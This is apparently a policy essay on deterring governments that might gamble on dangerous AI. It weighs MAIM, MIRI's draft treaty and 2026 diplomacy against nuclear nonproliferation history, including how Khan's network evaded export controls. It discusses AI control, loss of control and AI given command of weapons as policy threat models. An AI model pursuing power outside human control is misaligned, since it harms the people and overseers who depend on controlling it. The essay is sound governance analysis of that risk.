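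A believable promise not to attack would be enough to give a ruler something to lose if his only danger were the states threatening him. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) describes an "assurance dilemma" in which the steps a state takes to make its threat believable also make its promise of mercy less believable. Massing troops on a border shows that a state can attack, but it also suggests that the state has already decided to.

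Pauly gives three reasons why a government might expect punishment even after it gives in. The threatening state may have other demands and use the same sanctions to enforce them. Another state, or a hostile faction within the threatening state, may attack anyway. And by admitting to a secret programme, the government may give its enemies a reason to go to war. He proposes attaching a separate penalty to each demand, keeping anyone who might wreck the talks out of them, and showing the government privately that its secret is already known.

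Libya is one of his main cases. The United States bombed it in 1986 and for the next twelve years wanted Gaddafi gone. No threat could persuade him to accept that, and he continued to pursue nuclear weapons. In 1998 Washington dropped its demand for his removal and began handling the remaining disputes separately. The United Nations would lift its sanctions if Libya handed over two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, while American sanctions would stay until Libya gave up its banned weapons. Libya surrendered the suspects the following year.

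The attacks of 11 September 2001 made American threats more believable, but Gaddafi responded by expanding his programme. Around the end of that year, Libya paid the Pakistani nuclear smuggler A. Q. Khan at least $100 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Secret talks about the weapons began in March 2003. American and British officials excluded Israel and John Bolton, a senior American official known for his hard line. In October they seized a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. They told the Libyans privately instead of announcing it, and within two weeks Libya let in a team of weapons experts.

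In December, American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein in Iraq. Gaddafi worried that he would be next and hesitated to disarm. If he had been acting from fear alone, the capture should have hurried him. The British prime minister, Tony Blair, telephoned to reassure him, and two days later Libya announced that it would disarm.

This sequence is good evidence that Gaddafi wanted assurance, but it doesn't show that assurance was decisive. Libya's nuclear programme had struggled for decades, and sanctions had helped halve its oil production, so he was giving up little for a large reward. Pauly also reports a case that goes against his theory. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003, soon after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had made much effort to reassure it. Severe enough fear can apparently produce concessions without a believable promise, at least for a while.

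Libya had sent away everything it bought from Khan by September 2004. In 2006 Britain signed a letter in which the two countries agreed not to use force against each other. Five years later Britain and the United States joined an air campaign that helped rebels overthrow Gaddafi. They do not seem to have planned this when they made the deal in 2003. By 2011 the United States had a different president, whose advisers expected Gaddafi to massacre civilians. According to the accounts Pauly collected, the deal hardly came up in their discussions, although a few younger staff worried that countries such as Iran might conclude that they needed nuclear weapons.

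Others did draw that lesson. Krcmaric's draft cites an article in which the international relations scholars Kenneth Waltz and Mira Rapp-Hooper argued that North Korea's Kim Jong Il had learned from the fall of rulers without nuclear weapons never to give up his own. Iran is a partial exception. Its supreme leader complained that the Americans went back on their commitments, yet Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Pauly attributes this partly to the care the other side took with its assurances. The United States abandoned the agreement in 2018. A government that gets a similar offer about AI will know both cases and will probably want more than a signed letter.

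Pauly's remedies can apply to a secret AI project. Enforcers could reserve one set of sanctions for the AI rule alone and lift them when the violation stops, even if they still have other complaints. If they knew a government had let an AI into a data centre, they could privately show that government the evidence, so that confessing would reveal nothing new. These steps would work best early, because a ruler who already depends on the AI has more to give up than Gaddafi did.

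### Reassurance from the country ahead

A country that pulls far enough ahead in AI could make its rivals desperate without threatening them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might promise not to destroy other states if AI gave it the power to do so. Their main concern is that a rival might start a war to stop the United States from gaining that power. They add that fear of that power might also drive foreign governments to develop and use AI recklessly to keep up, the behaviour that a rule against empowering dangerous AI is meant to prevent.

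The promise has to hold after what they call a power shift. A state usually keeps its word partly because others can punish it if it doesn't, but a state with overwhelming power may no longer care what others think or do. In their model, an aggressive leader keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination, and those gains could be enormous.

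A leader would prove little by spending heavily on its good intentions now, because an aggressive leader would spend the money too. It has even more to gain than a peaceful one from keeping its rivals quiet until it is ready.

The promise also has to hold after a "type shift", a change in what the leading country wants. A new president may have different aims, or the same president's aims may change once total victory is possible. The 2003 bargain with Libya broke down in a similar way, after a change of president and under circumstances neither side had foreseen.

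Patell and Guest suggest several measures the United States could begin now. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI models should behave. Congress could demand a say before the president launched a first strike, meaning an attack intended to leave the other side unable to retaliate. These measures would make breaking the promise more politically damaging, but a determined government could reverse them.

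A deposit would be harder to ignore. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its word, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States might be strong enough to take them back, but it would have to strike the host while attacking its victim. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

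The strongest measures, called foreclosure guarantees, would make it impossible or nearly impossible for the leader to destroy its rivals. The leader might build AI systems that cannot design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks, or that refuse to do so even when their own government orders it. Its promise would then no longer depend on who was president. A rival certain that such a guarantee was in place would have no reason to fear the leader's AI.

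Nobody yet knows how to guarantee to rivals that an AI will stay limited. Developers cannot make AI systems reliably refuse forbidden tasks. A rival would have to verify both that the known systems were limited and that there were no secret ones. An AI limited to ordinary research might still discover something with military uses, or help to build a successor without the limits. Preventing that would mean making some of an AI's behaviour permanent, and Patell and Guest point out that people may need to change an AI's goals to correct dangerous mistakes. A guarantee meant to reassure rivals could therefore make the AI less safe.

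Narrower limits may be more practical. A missile that disables itself when it crosses a certain border needs only location data, whereas one that fires only in self-defence needs a way to determine who started the war. A rival could check the border limit more easily, but would be reassured only if such weapons made up most of the leader's arsenal.

These difficulties are greatest if the rival is sure it will be destroyed unless it fights. In practice it will doubt whether AI can give anyone such an advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it to destroy other countries. Suppose that destruction would be five times as bad for the rival as a war to prevent it. The rival then fights if it puts the chance of destruction above 20 percent. If it is certain of all three points, a promise has to lower that chance from 100 percent to 20. If it gives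 each a 70 percent chance, the chance of destruction is 34 percent, and the promise has to remove only about two fifths of it. At 50 percent each, the chance is below 13 percent, and the rival stays at peace without any promise.

The same reasoning applies to a government tempted by a dangerous AI. The ruler in the earlier example, who saw a 90% chance of being overthrown, had a baseline of 0.08. If the leading country were the reason for his fear, even a promise that only halved that chance would raise his baseline to 0.44. The promise might not have to be permanent, since he may expect his country to catch up.

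### When help becomes ransom

Raising a desperate ruler's baseline is most realistic when the enforcers themselves are the danger he faces, because they can remove it by changing their own plans. It is much harder when they want him to fall, as the Allies did when they demanded unconditional surrender, or when his ruin would come from elsewhere and they would have to rescue him with money, protection or a share in the profits of AI.

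Rescuing desperate actors invites blackmail in a way that promising them restraint doesn't. A government that nobody was going to invade gains little from a promise not to invade, and a ruler who is secure in office gains little from an offer of safe exile, so neither has much reason to fake desperation to get one. But everyone can use money, so a government that sees its neighbour receive aid for keeping an AI switched off has a reason to start its own AI programme. Patell and Guest worry about a milder version of this problem, in which a country that learns to make binding promises faces pressure to make too many. They suggest limiting such promises to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty.

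The gain needed to keep a ruler obedient may also rise. When punishment is certain, the smallest gain that works is the AI's chance of saving him minus his baseline. If his baseline is 0.03 and the AI has a 5 percent chance, a gain of just over 0.02 is enough. If better AI raises that chance to 40 percent, he needs a gain of 0.37. He could come back every year with a larger demand and a more believable threat.

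One protection is to pay a ruler to give up the means of carrying out a threat, rather than to promise not to use them. A ruler who accepts aid for leaving his chips idle can threaten to use them again, but not once he has shipped them abroad. After Libya gave up its centrifuges, it could not demand another payment for them, but it had also lost its best means of holding Britain and the United States to their side of the bargain.

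An exchange in stages reduces the risk for both sides, because each step puts less at stake than a single exchange would. The government could give up some of its chips, receive part of the relief, and continue only if the other side had kept its word. Model weights are harder to trade this way, because a government can hand over one copy and keep another.

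## Testing the threats in proposed rules on AI

Two of the most detailed plans for keeping states from building dangerous AI have other states attack the data centres as a final step. Hendrycks and colleagues published one, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in March 2025. The other is a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. The threat of such an attack may do little to deter a government that expects to fall anyway.

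### Sabotage as a threat and as an act

MAIM begins with the prediction that great powers will try to stop any rival from getting superintelligence to itself. A state that succeeded could invent weapons that disarm its nuclear rivals, or it could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Its rivals would start by spying on the project and then sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that did not work, they could turn to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on the data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A state that foresaw this would not begin the project. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a standoff that may soon exist between major powers, and that they do not advocate such attacks.

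They also suggest ways to make the standoff safer. States would build data centres far from cities, accept some inspections and tell one another which projects would provoke an attack. The main provocation they have in mind is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AIs carry out AI research without human help.

The prospect of losing a project to sabotage is deterrence by denial, while actual sabotage denies the capability by wrecking the machines. Only the wider hostilities at the end of the escalation are mainly punishment. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM relies on stopping a project early, not on retaliating afterwards. The fear of sabotage can therefore deter even if nobody could tell who was responsible.

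Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND noticed a weakness in threats to destroy a state's AI programme. The state loses the programme whether it gives it up or its rivals destroy it. As with any denial that carries no further penalty, the government may as well try to continue.

Adapting the earlier formula shows how much else an attack has to cost. Suppose that sabotage stops the project with probability s and takes c from the ruler on top of the project itself. If sabotage fails, the AI has a chance r of bringing him the best outcome, and otherwise it leaves him at his baseline, b. He obeys if what he expects to lose is greater than what he expects to gain:

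s × c > (1 − s) × r × (1 − b)

The table shows how likely sabotage has to be if the AI would otherwise have a 40 percent chance of giving the ruler what he wants.

| Baseline (b) | Loss beyond the project (c) | Chance of sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 44% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 (everything he has) | 88% |

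An attack that also damaged the rest of a secure country's computer industry could deter its ruler even if the attack was more likely to fail than succeed. A desperate ruler has so little else to lose that only sabotage that is almost certain to succeed would deter him, even if the accompanying hostilities would destroy him.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that their standoff would not restrain everyone. They say it works only if dangerous AI stays in the hands of "rational actors", and they pair it with efforts to keep advanced chips and AI capabilities from spreading. But rationality is the wrong test for a desperate ruler, who weighs gains and losses as carefully as anyone else. In the last two rows of the table, he gambles because doing so gives him a better expected outcome.

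### Seeing the project and reaching it

States can sabotage a project only if they find it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives several reasons why they may not. Spies can count chips and data centres, but that won't reveal a better algorithm. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington when it released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American developers did on comparable models. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for an intelligence service to follow, and the work may be spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying is also dangerous, because agents who monitor a rival's progress can steal its secrets and speed up their own country's programme.

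Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, American officials might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. If they missed a real breakthrough, they would respond too late or not at all. AI Frontiers also describes a spiral in which each side thinks the other is about to attack, and so has a reason to attack first. A government that expects an attack expects to lose its AI programme even if it obeys, so the threat has left it with less to lose by disobeying.

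In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a war. A retaliatory nuclear strike is almost sure to devastate its target, whereas the victim of an attack on data centres can rebuild them or move the training elsewhere. Saboteurs also risk retaliation. The 2018 American nuclear policy review suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than a nuclear response, in which case their threat to sabotage an American project would not be credible.

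Past sabotage gives little reason to expect that attacks on AI projects would be almost certain to succeed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy if someone corrupts a run. In tabletop crisis exercises, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both sides have continued more slowly. Cyberattacks and even missile strikes had not halted AI development in any exercise that MIRI's analyst had seen, though the sample was small.

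Strikes on a great power would be harder still. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A smaller state with two or three large data centres is much more exposed. A government losing a war may well be that exposed. If so, sabotage could stop its AI project even though the threat of sabotage had not deterred it.

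A threatened government can also hide its work or hurry. Wildeford and Delaney describe how a state might harden its data centres, hide its progress and promise massive retaliation against any saboteur. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues point out that a state which reaches superintelligence before it is attacked may be able to prevent the attack, and they fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A secure government that hurries gives up safety work it would rather do. A ruler with a month left would hurry anyway, so the threat mainly gives him another reason for secrecy.

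Keeping AI projects vulnerable to sabotage may even help such a ruler. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, considers whether tight security might do harm by preventing other countries from seeing what a project is doing. It also warns that AI companies fall far short of the security needed to stop states from stealing model weights. The same weak defences that let a rival sabotage a project could let a desperate government copy the finished model. That government would then have a dangerous AI without having built anything that others could detect or bomb beforehand. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article, counted the theft of weights as arguably a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the leader and everyone else. That reasoning makes sense between two great powers that fear each other's lead, but allowing theft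 is a poor way to keep the technology from a government that would use it recklessly.

### A rival that races at all costs

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. States will spy on each other's projects and consider attacking them with or without a written doctrine, and they think an agreed sequence of steps is safer than improvised attacks. They add that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also don't think a threat needs a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that they might answer a cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how bad the attack would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid.

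Deterring attacks on the American power grid is a weak comparison for deterring a desperate actor. A government gives up very little by leaving the grid alone, so even a vague risk of nuclear war is enough to restrain it, but a desperate government that gives up an AI might be giving up its only chance of survival.

Hendrycks and Khoja also consider a rival determined to build superintelligence whatever the consequences. They argue that MAIM would still be useful, because other states could escalate in steps and tie their worst threats to the most dangerous methods, which would push the rival towards safer ones. The rival would also have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres. If it pressed on and refused to negotiate, the other states would know that it was hostile and could consider stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would press on against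 such a response.

Some of these measures would work on a ruler facing ruin. Forcing him to divert electricity, engineers and air defences to protecting his servers makes the AI less likely to save him, whatever he thinks of the threat. Pushing him towards safer methods works only if he has time to use them. Treating his defiance as proof of hostile intentions could be a serious mistake, because a government that fears an invasion has the same reasons to fortify its data centres and refuse inspectors as one that wants to dominate its neighbours.

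Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that anyone would press on, but this assumes that every state has a tolerable alternative. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might not have one. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that such a country might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A state willing to start a war for fear of falling behind might also take the lesser risk of trusting an AI it could not control.

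Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious. They think deterrence deserves further study, especially if a catastrophe looked imminent, but they expect it to be temporary because better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make sabotage possible. If AI projects also became good at resisting cyberattacks, deterrence would depend on missiles. They also note that MAIM works only between governments that already believe in it, since a government that does not see why its rivals are alarmed will not expect them to attack.

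Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not think these problems settle the matter, because an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war and they cannot say which risk is greater. A standoff could also give researchers more time to make AI safe, but it could encourage states to train AIs to outwit and overpower an enemy. They prefer enforceable agreements, under which a state would lose more by breaking the rules than by keeping them.

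Mazarr proposes dropping the threat of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and each would protect, disperse and duplicate its own so that an attacker could not escape retaliation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the American AI industry resilient instead of slowing rivals down. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no state would face a single moment at which it had to act or be subjugated.

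If he is right, fewer governments will become desperate because of AI, and a promise not to attack would raise the baseline of those that fear a strike. Neither would help a ruler facing defeat for other reasons, since the retaliation is aimed at states that attack AI infrastructure, not those that hand power to an AI. Hardened and hidden data centres would also be harder to disable once a government had given a dangerous AI control of them.

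### Protective Actions in the draft treaty

MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would replace a standoff between rivals with a rule that they enforce together. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training, track chips and restrict research. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the coalition's Executive Council found against the state, the council could demand more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

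Under Article XII, a member state may act when it has credible evidence that someone is building or deploying superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The offender need not be a government or a signatory. Except in an emergency, members must first try other measures, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips, or use military force to disable or destroy its hardware.

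The article also limits the attacker. Any action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must not use the operation to change the regime, take territory or pursue wider military aims, and must stop once the danger has passed. Other members agree not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action and can penalise a state that abuses the article.

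These limits assure a ruler that he would lose his data centres but not his life. MAIM largely lacks this kind of assurance, which matters most to a ruler who suspects that complaints about his AI are an excuse to overthrow him. The limits also leave him something to lose after an attack. However, he may find it hard to believe such an assurance from states that are bombing his country, and a government that had decided to remove him could claim that only a new regime would end the danger.

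For a ruler who expects rebels to hang him, the same limits mean the threat carries no punishment. A strike that destroys only his AI hardware leaves him no worse off than before, a loss of zero in the formula above. Sanctions would take longer to hurt him than he has left. The coalition could frighten him more by threatening everything he has, but it would then have to give up the limits that reassure everyone else.

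A strike can still stop a ruler with nothing left to lose, so Article XII is more useful against a ruined government as a way to remove the machines than as a warning. This use depends heavily on finding the project early. If the strike fails, the AI will be running under the control of a ruler who has just been at war with the coalition.

Scher and colleagues say that military action must be available so that the treaty holds even for actors who wrongly see recklessly built superintelligence as beneficial. They have governments in mind. Suppose a ruler has a baseline of 0.5 and thinks an AI has a 90 percent chance of making his country supreme. Even the certainty of the worst punishment would not deter him. But if scientists convinced him that the chance was 20 percent, that punishment would be more than enough. Evidence and threats work well together on such a ruler because he has much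 to lose and has made a mistake that others can correct.

A ruler at 0.03 who thinks an AI has a 5 percent chance of saving him may not be making a mistake by choosing it. He can accept everything MIRI says about the danger and still prefer the AI to the rebels, unless he cares enough about the people who would die with him. The commentary on the draft calls the incentives to cheat "apparent (illusory)", arguing that everyone loses a race to superintelligence. The incentive is illusory for a government that would otherwise have a decent future, but real for one that would lose everything by obeying. The claim about Article XII therefore does not cover those who understand the danger and gamble anyway.

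Scher and colleagues come close to this problem when they discuss how the treaty might fail. They write that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A country in that position would be a member that had been secure but became desperate because someone else cheated.

Article XII would be harder to enforce against a great power than against a small one. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and inspecting a suspected site would require the council's consensus, so either could block an inspection of itself. The other could still act on its own evidence, because the article does not require prior approval. But it would then be attacking a nuclear power, and the violator's earlier promise not to retaliate would offer little protection.

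The draft also concentrates on training new models, while a desperate government may only want to use an existing one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if someone had already trained a system capable of catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more intrusive measures. Article XII covers the deployment of superintelligence, but it does not clearly cover a ruler who gives command of his missiles to a weaker model he already has. A rule against empowering dangerous AI would have to name that act and reserve some penalty for it.

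Earlier limits would make any of these threats work better. MIRI's critique of MAIM recommends drawing the line at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers, long before an AI can do its own research. Chip factories are hard to disguise, and a less capable AI is less likely to save a desperate ruler. In the example above, if the AI has a 40 percent chance of saving a ruler at 0.05 who would lose everything, deterring him takes an 88 percent chance of sabotage. If the AI has only a 5 percent chance of saving him, a 49 percent chance of sabotage is enough.

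### What is binding in December 2026

No international agreement appears to set a penalty for a government that builds a dangerous AI or gives it power, and the most recent diplomatic efforts have not changed that. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on companies, but it exempts AI that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), a declaration on advanced AI. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating AI models and managing their risks, and call for quick results on incident reporting and verification. The Dutch government published the text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) and classifies it as a diplomatic statement.

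*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the call, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Their promises included ways to shut AI systems down. The United States and China did not sign, and the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it lacked enforcement power. A signatory that broke its promises would risk embarrassment, which matters to a company that wants customers and governments to trust it but hardly at all to a ruler fighting for his life. The shutdown mechanisms could matter more if they stayed out of his control.

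Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen the same month. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that Trump spoke of a need for joint guardrails without giving details, and that China's account called for keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

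What Bessent described is closer to a rule against empowering AI than MIRI's limits on training are, because it concerns who controls the weapons. But nobody has announced how either country would check the other's compliance or respond to a breach. Each would have to rely on the other to keep believing that human control serves its own interests, and a country about to lose a war might stop believing that.

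In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. If it did, the law could restrain American companies, which have a great deal to lose, but it could not punish a foreign ruler and would affect him mainly indirectly. A government that feared American superintelligence would have less reason to gamble on its own AI if it could verify that American development had stopped, though it would know that a later Congress could repeal the law.

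The table compares how these measures affect three kinds of government. The first has a secure future, the second is in danger mainly from the states behind the rule or from its own rivals in AI, and the third faces ruin from another source, such as a revolution.

| Measure | What it threatens | Secure government | Government that fears the enforcers or its rivals | Government facing ruin from elsewhere |
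|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Sabotage of the project, then wider attacks | Deters if sabotage is fairly likely and costs more than the project | May lead it to hide, hurry or strike first | Deters only if sabotage is almost certain, but may still stop the project |
| Mazarr's resilience strategy | Retaliation for attacks on AI programmes | Deters such attacks, but not use of its own AI | Reassures it if it believes the promise not to attack | Does not affect its choice |
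| Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty | Sanctions, then sabotage or limited strikes | Deters, especially alongside evidence of the danger | The ban on regime change helps if it is believable | Threatens almost nothing it still has, but strikes may stop the project |
| Paris Call | Embarrassment | Some pressure on signatories | Little reassurance, since the United States and China did not sign | No deterrent |
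| Shenzhen talks | Nothing in writing | Depends on continued self-interest | Could reassure if each side could check the other | No deterrent |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not law) | Legal penalties within the United States | Would restrain American developers | Could reassure if it could verify the American pause | No deterrent abroad |

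## What the nuclear record shows about threats and denial

No state has yet used threats or denial against a government that wanted an AI to rescue it. But for half a century states have used both to stop others from building nuclear weapons, threatening governments that sought them and withholding the equipment they needed. If denial can replace threats against governments with little to lose, those governments should have ignored the threats but failed to get the means to build a weapon. Several ignored the threats, and some of those got the means anyway.

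### The states that never started

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argued that governments don't start nuclear programmes if they expect sanctions and would suffer badly from them. Sanctions are then never imposed, so these successes go unrecorded. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that think they can withstand the penalty. Sanctions have a poor reputation because Pakistan and North Korea built bombs despite them, but Miller argued that judging sanctions by such cases understates their effect. Fearon had described the same bias in studies of military crises.

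A country deterred by the threat of sanctions would not appear on a list of sanctioned countries, so Miller used a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000. He judged each country's vulnerability to sanctions by how much its economy and security depended on the United States. He then compared the periods before and after the late 1970s, when the United States began to impose sanctions regularly. Laws passed by Congress in 1976 and 1977 cut off American aid to countries trading in certain equipment for making bomb material. If the threat worked, countries that relied on the United States should have become less likely to seek a bomb after that.

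Miller found that they had. He also listed the sanctions that Washington actually imposed and found that since the late 1970s they had not stopped programmes already under way. The only governments to pursue the bomb in that period were what he calls "insulated, inward-looking regimes". Nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to a short Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*.

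South Korea and Taiwan, his two detailed cases, both had good reason to want a bomb because each faced an enemy that might destroy it. South Korea started a secret programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. In January 1976, under American pressure that put the alliance in question, it gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan gave in to American pressure in the late 1970s, resumed some of its nuclear work, and gave in again in 1988 after one of its nuclear scientists defected to the United States. Both countries had a tolerable future under American protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw.

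Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, adds that threats can stop a programme that has already begun, provided the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Its cases are Taiwan and Pakistan. Washington cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, but restored it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan and the United States needed Pakistan's help. The threat then lost its force, and Pakistan built the bomb while receiving American money.

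These findings support part of the theory. A threat to withdraw trade, aid and protection can deter only a government that receives them. But a government with little to lose from American sanctions may still have a lot to lose in other ways. Suppose a bomb would improve a government's position by 0.1 on the earlier scale, and that sanctions would follow even if the programme succeeded. A government that would lose 0.3 from the sanctions obeys, while one that would lose 0.02 builds the bomb. Both could have a baseline of 0.6 and so still fear an invasion. Most of Miller's insulated regimes were like the second government, hard to deter with sanctions but not desperate.

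Scholars have received the argument well. In a roundtable on Miller's later book from ISSF, a forum for security studies, the political scientist Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on sanctions convincing from the mid-1970s onwards. It is harder to show that sanctions alone prevented proliferation. The countries that depended on the United States in other ways also relied on it for defence, and a well-defended country has less need for a bomb. *In the Shadow of the Umbrella* (Ladha, 2017) finds that American security guarantees were remarkably useful in preventing proliferation, though Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all went some way towards a bomb despite having them. The effects of guarantees and threats are also hard to separate, because the United States can threaten to withdraw a guarantee.

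Dependent countries may also have absorbed American norms against the bomb, as Miller allows. Bell (2023) lists several other tools that Washington used in the same decades, including private deals and leverage over civilian nuclear power. The main exporters also tightened their controls on nuclear equipment in the same few years, and this rival explanation is the one that most complicates a comparison of threats with denial. Countries that relied on American reactors and fuel were then more exposed to a cut in supply as well as to a cut in aid, so some of what looks like deterrence in Miller's data could be denial.

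### Export controls and how Khan got round them

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what to control and enforce the rules through their own laws. One list covers goods made specially for nuclear work, such as reactors and the centrifuges that enrich uranium by separating out the kind that can sustain a chain reaction. Members sell these only under conditions that include inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. A second list, added in 1992, covers dual-use goods such as high-strength steel and vacuum pumps, which also have ordinary industrial uses.

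A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its government for a licence. Officials check who the buyer is and what the item is for, and can refuse the licence. Members of the group tell one another about refusals, so a buyer can't simply place the same order in another country. Many governments can also stop the sale of an unlisted item if they suspect it is going to a weapons programme.

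Denial has worked most clearly with large plants that few countries could build. South Korea lost its chance to buy a French plutonium plant in 1976, and France backed out of a similar sale to Pakistan in 1978. Pakistan then had no reactor for producing weapons plutonium until 1998, a delay of about two decades on that route. But it had already turned to uranium, and it had a bomb by the time it had the reactor.

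For smaller goods, the evidence is more indirect. *Sanctions and third party compliance with US foreign policy* examines trade since the end of the Cold War and finds that when the United States puts relevant sanctions on a country, other countries sell it fewer dual-use goods. American sanctions therefore work partly by denying the target goods, even where they do not change its mind. Trade figures do not show how much was smuggled in, or how much the shortfall slowed any particular weapons programme.

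Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, exploited the gaps in these controls. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He went home at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs, knowing which firms made the parts. Pakistan then bought the parts it needed from those firms piece by piece. Export rules at the time covered complete centrifuges much better than their components, and many suppliers were willing to sell.

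Khan later became a supplier himself. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. His network used trading companies in Dubai to hide who the buyers were and had parts made in countries with weak controls, so each government saw only the part of the business that crossed its own border. A Malaysian factory that made centrifuge components for Libya said it had not known what they were for.

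After the network was exposed, Khan confessed on television in 2004 and Pakistan put him under house arrest. That cut off the supply of parts, but Iran and North Korea already had the designs and could make their own machines. Khan's customers were the kind of government that the threats Miller studied had failed to deter. Sanctions kept most countries out of the market, leaving the smugglers with the buyers who had the least to fear from being caught. Even these buyers could not count on getting a bomb from the equipment. Libya still hadn't got its purchases working when it gave them up.

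### How hard a centrifuge is to build

Khan's customers had help, but the nuclear scientist R. Scott Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) that many states no longer need it. Machine tools and access to information have improved greatly since engineers developed the simple centrifuge in the 1960s, so a developing country might now build one without importing anything that export controls could stop.

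Part of Kemp's evidence is how little a centrifuge plant requires. The American enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in the Second World War used a different method, gaseous diffusion. Kemp writes, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), that it employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. He estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

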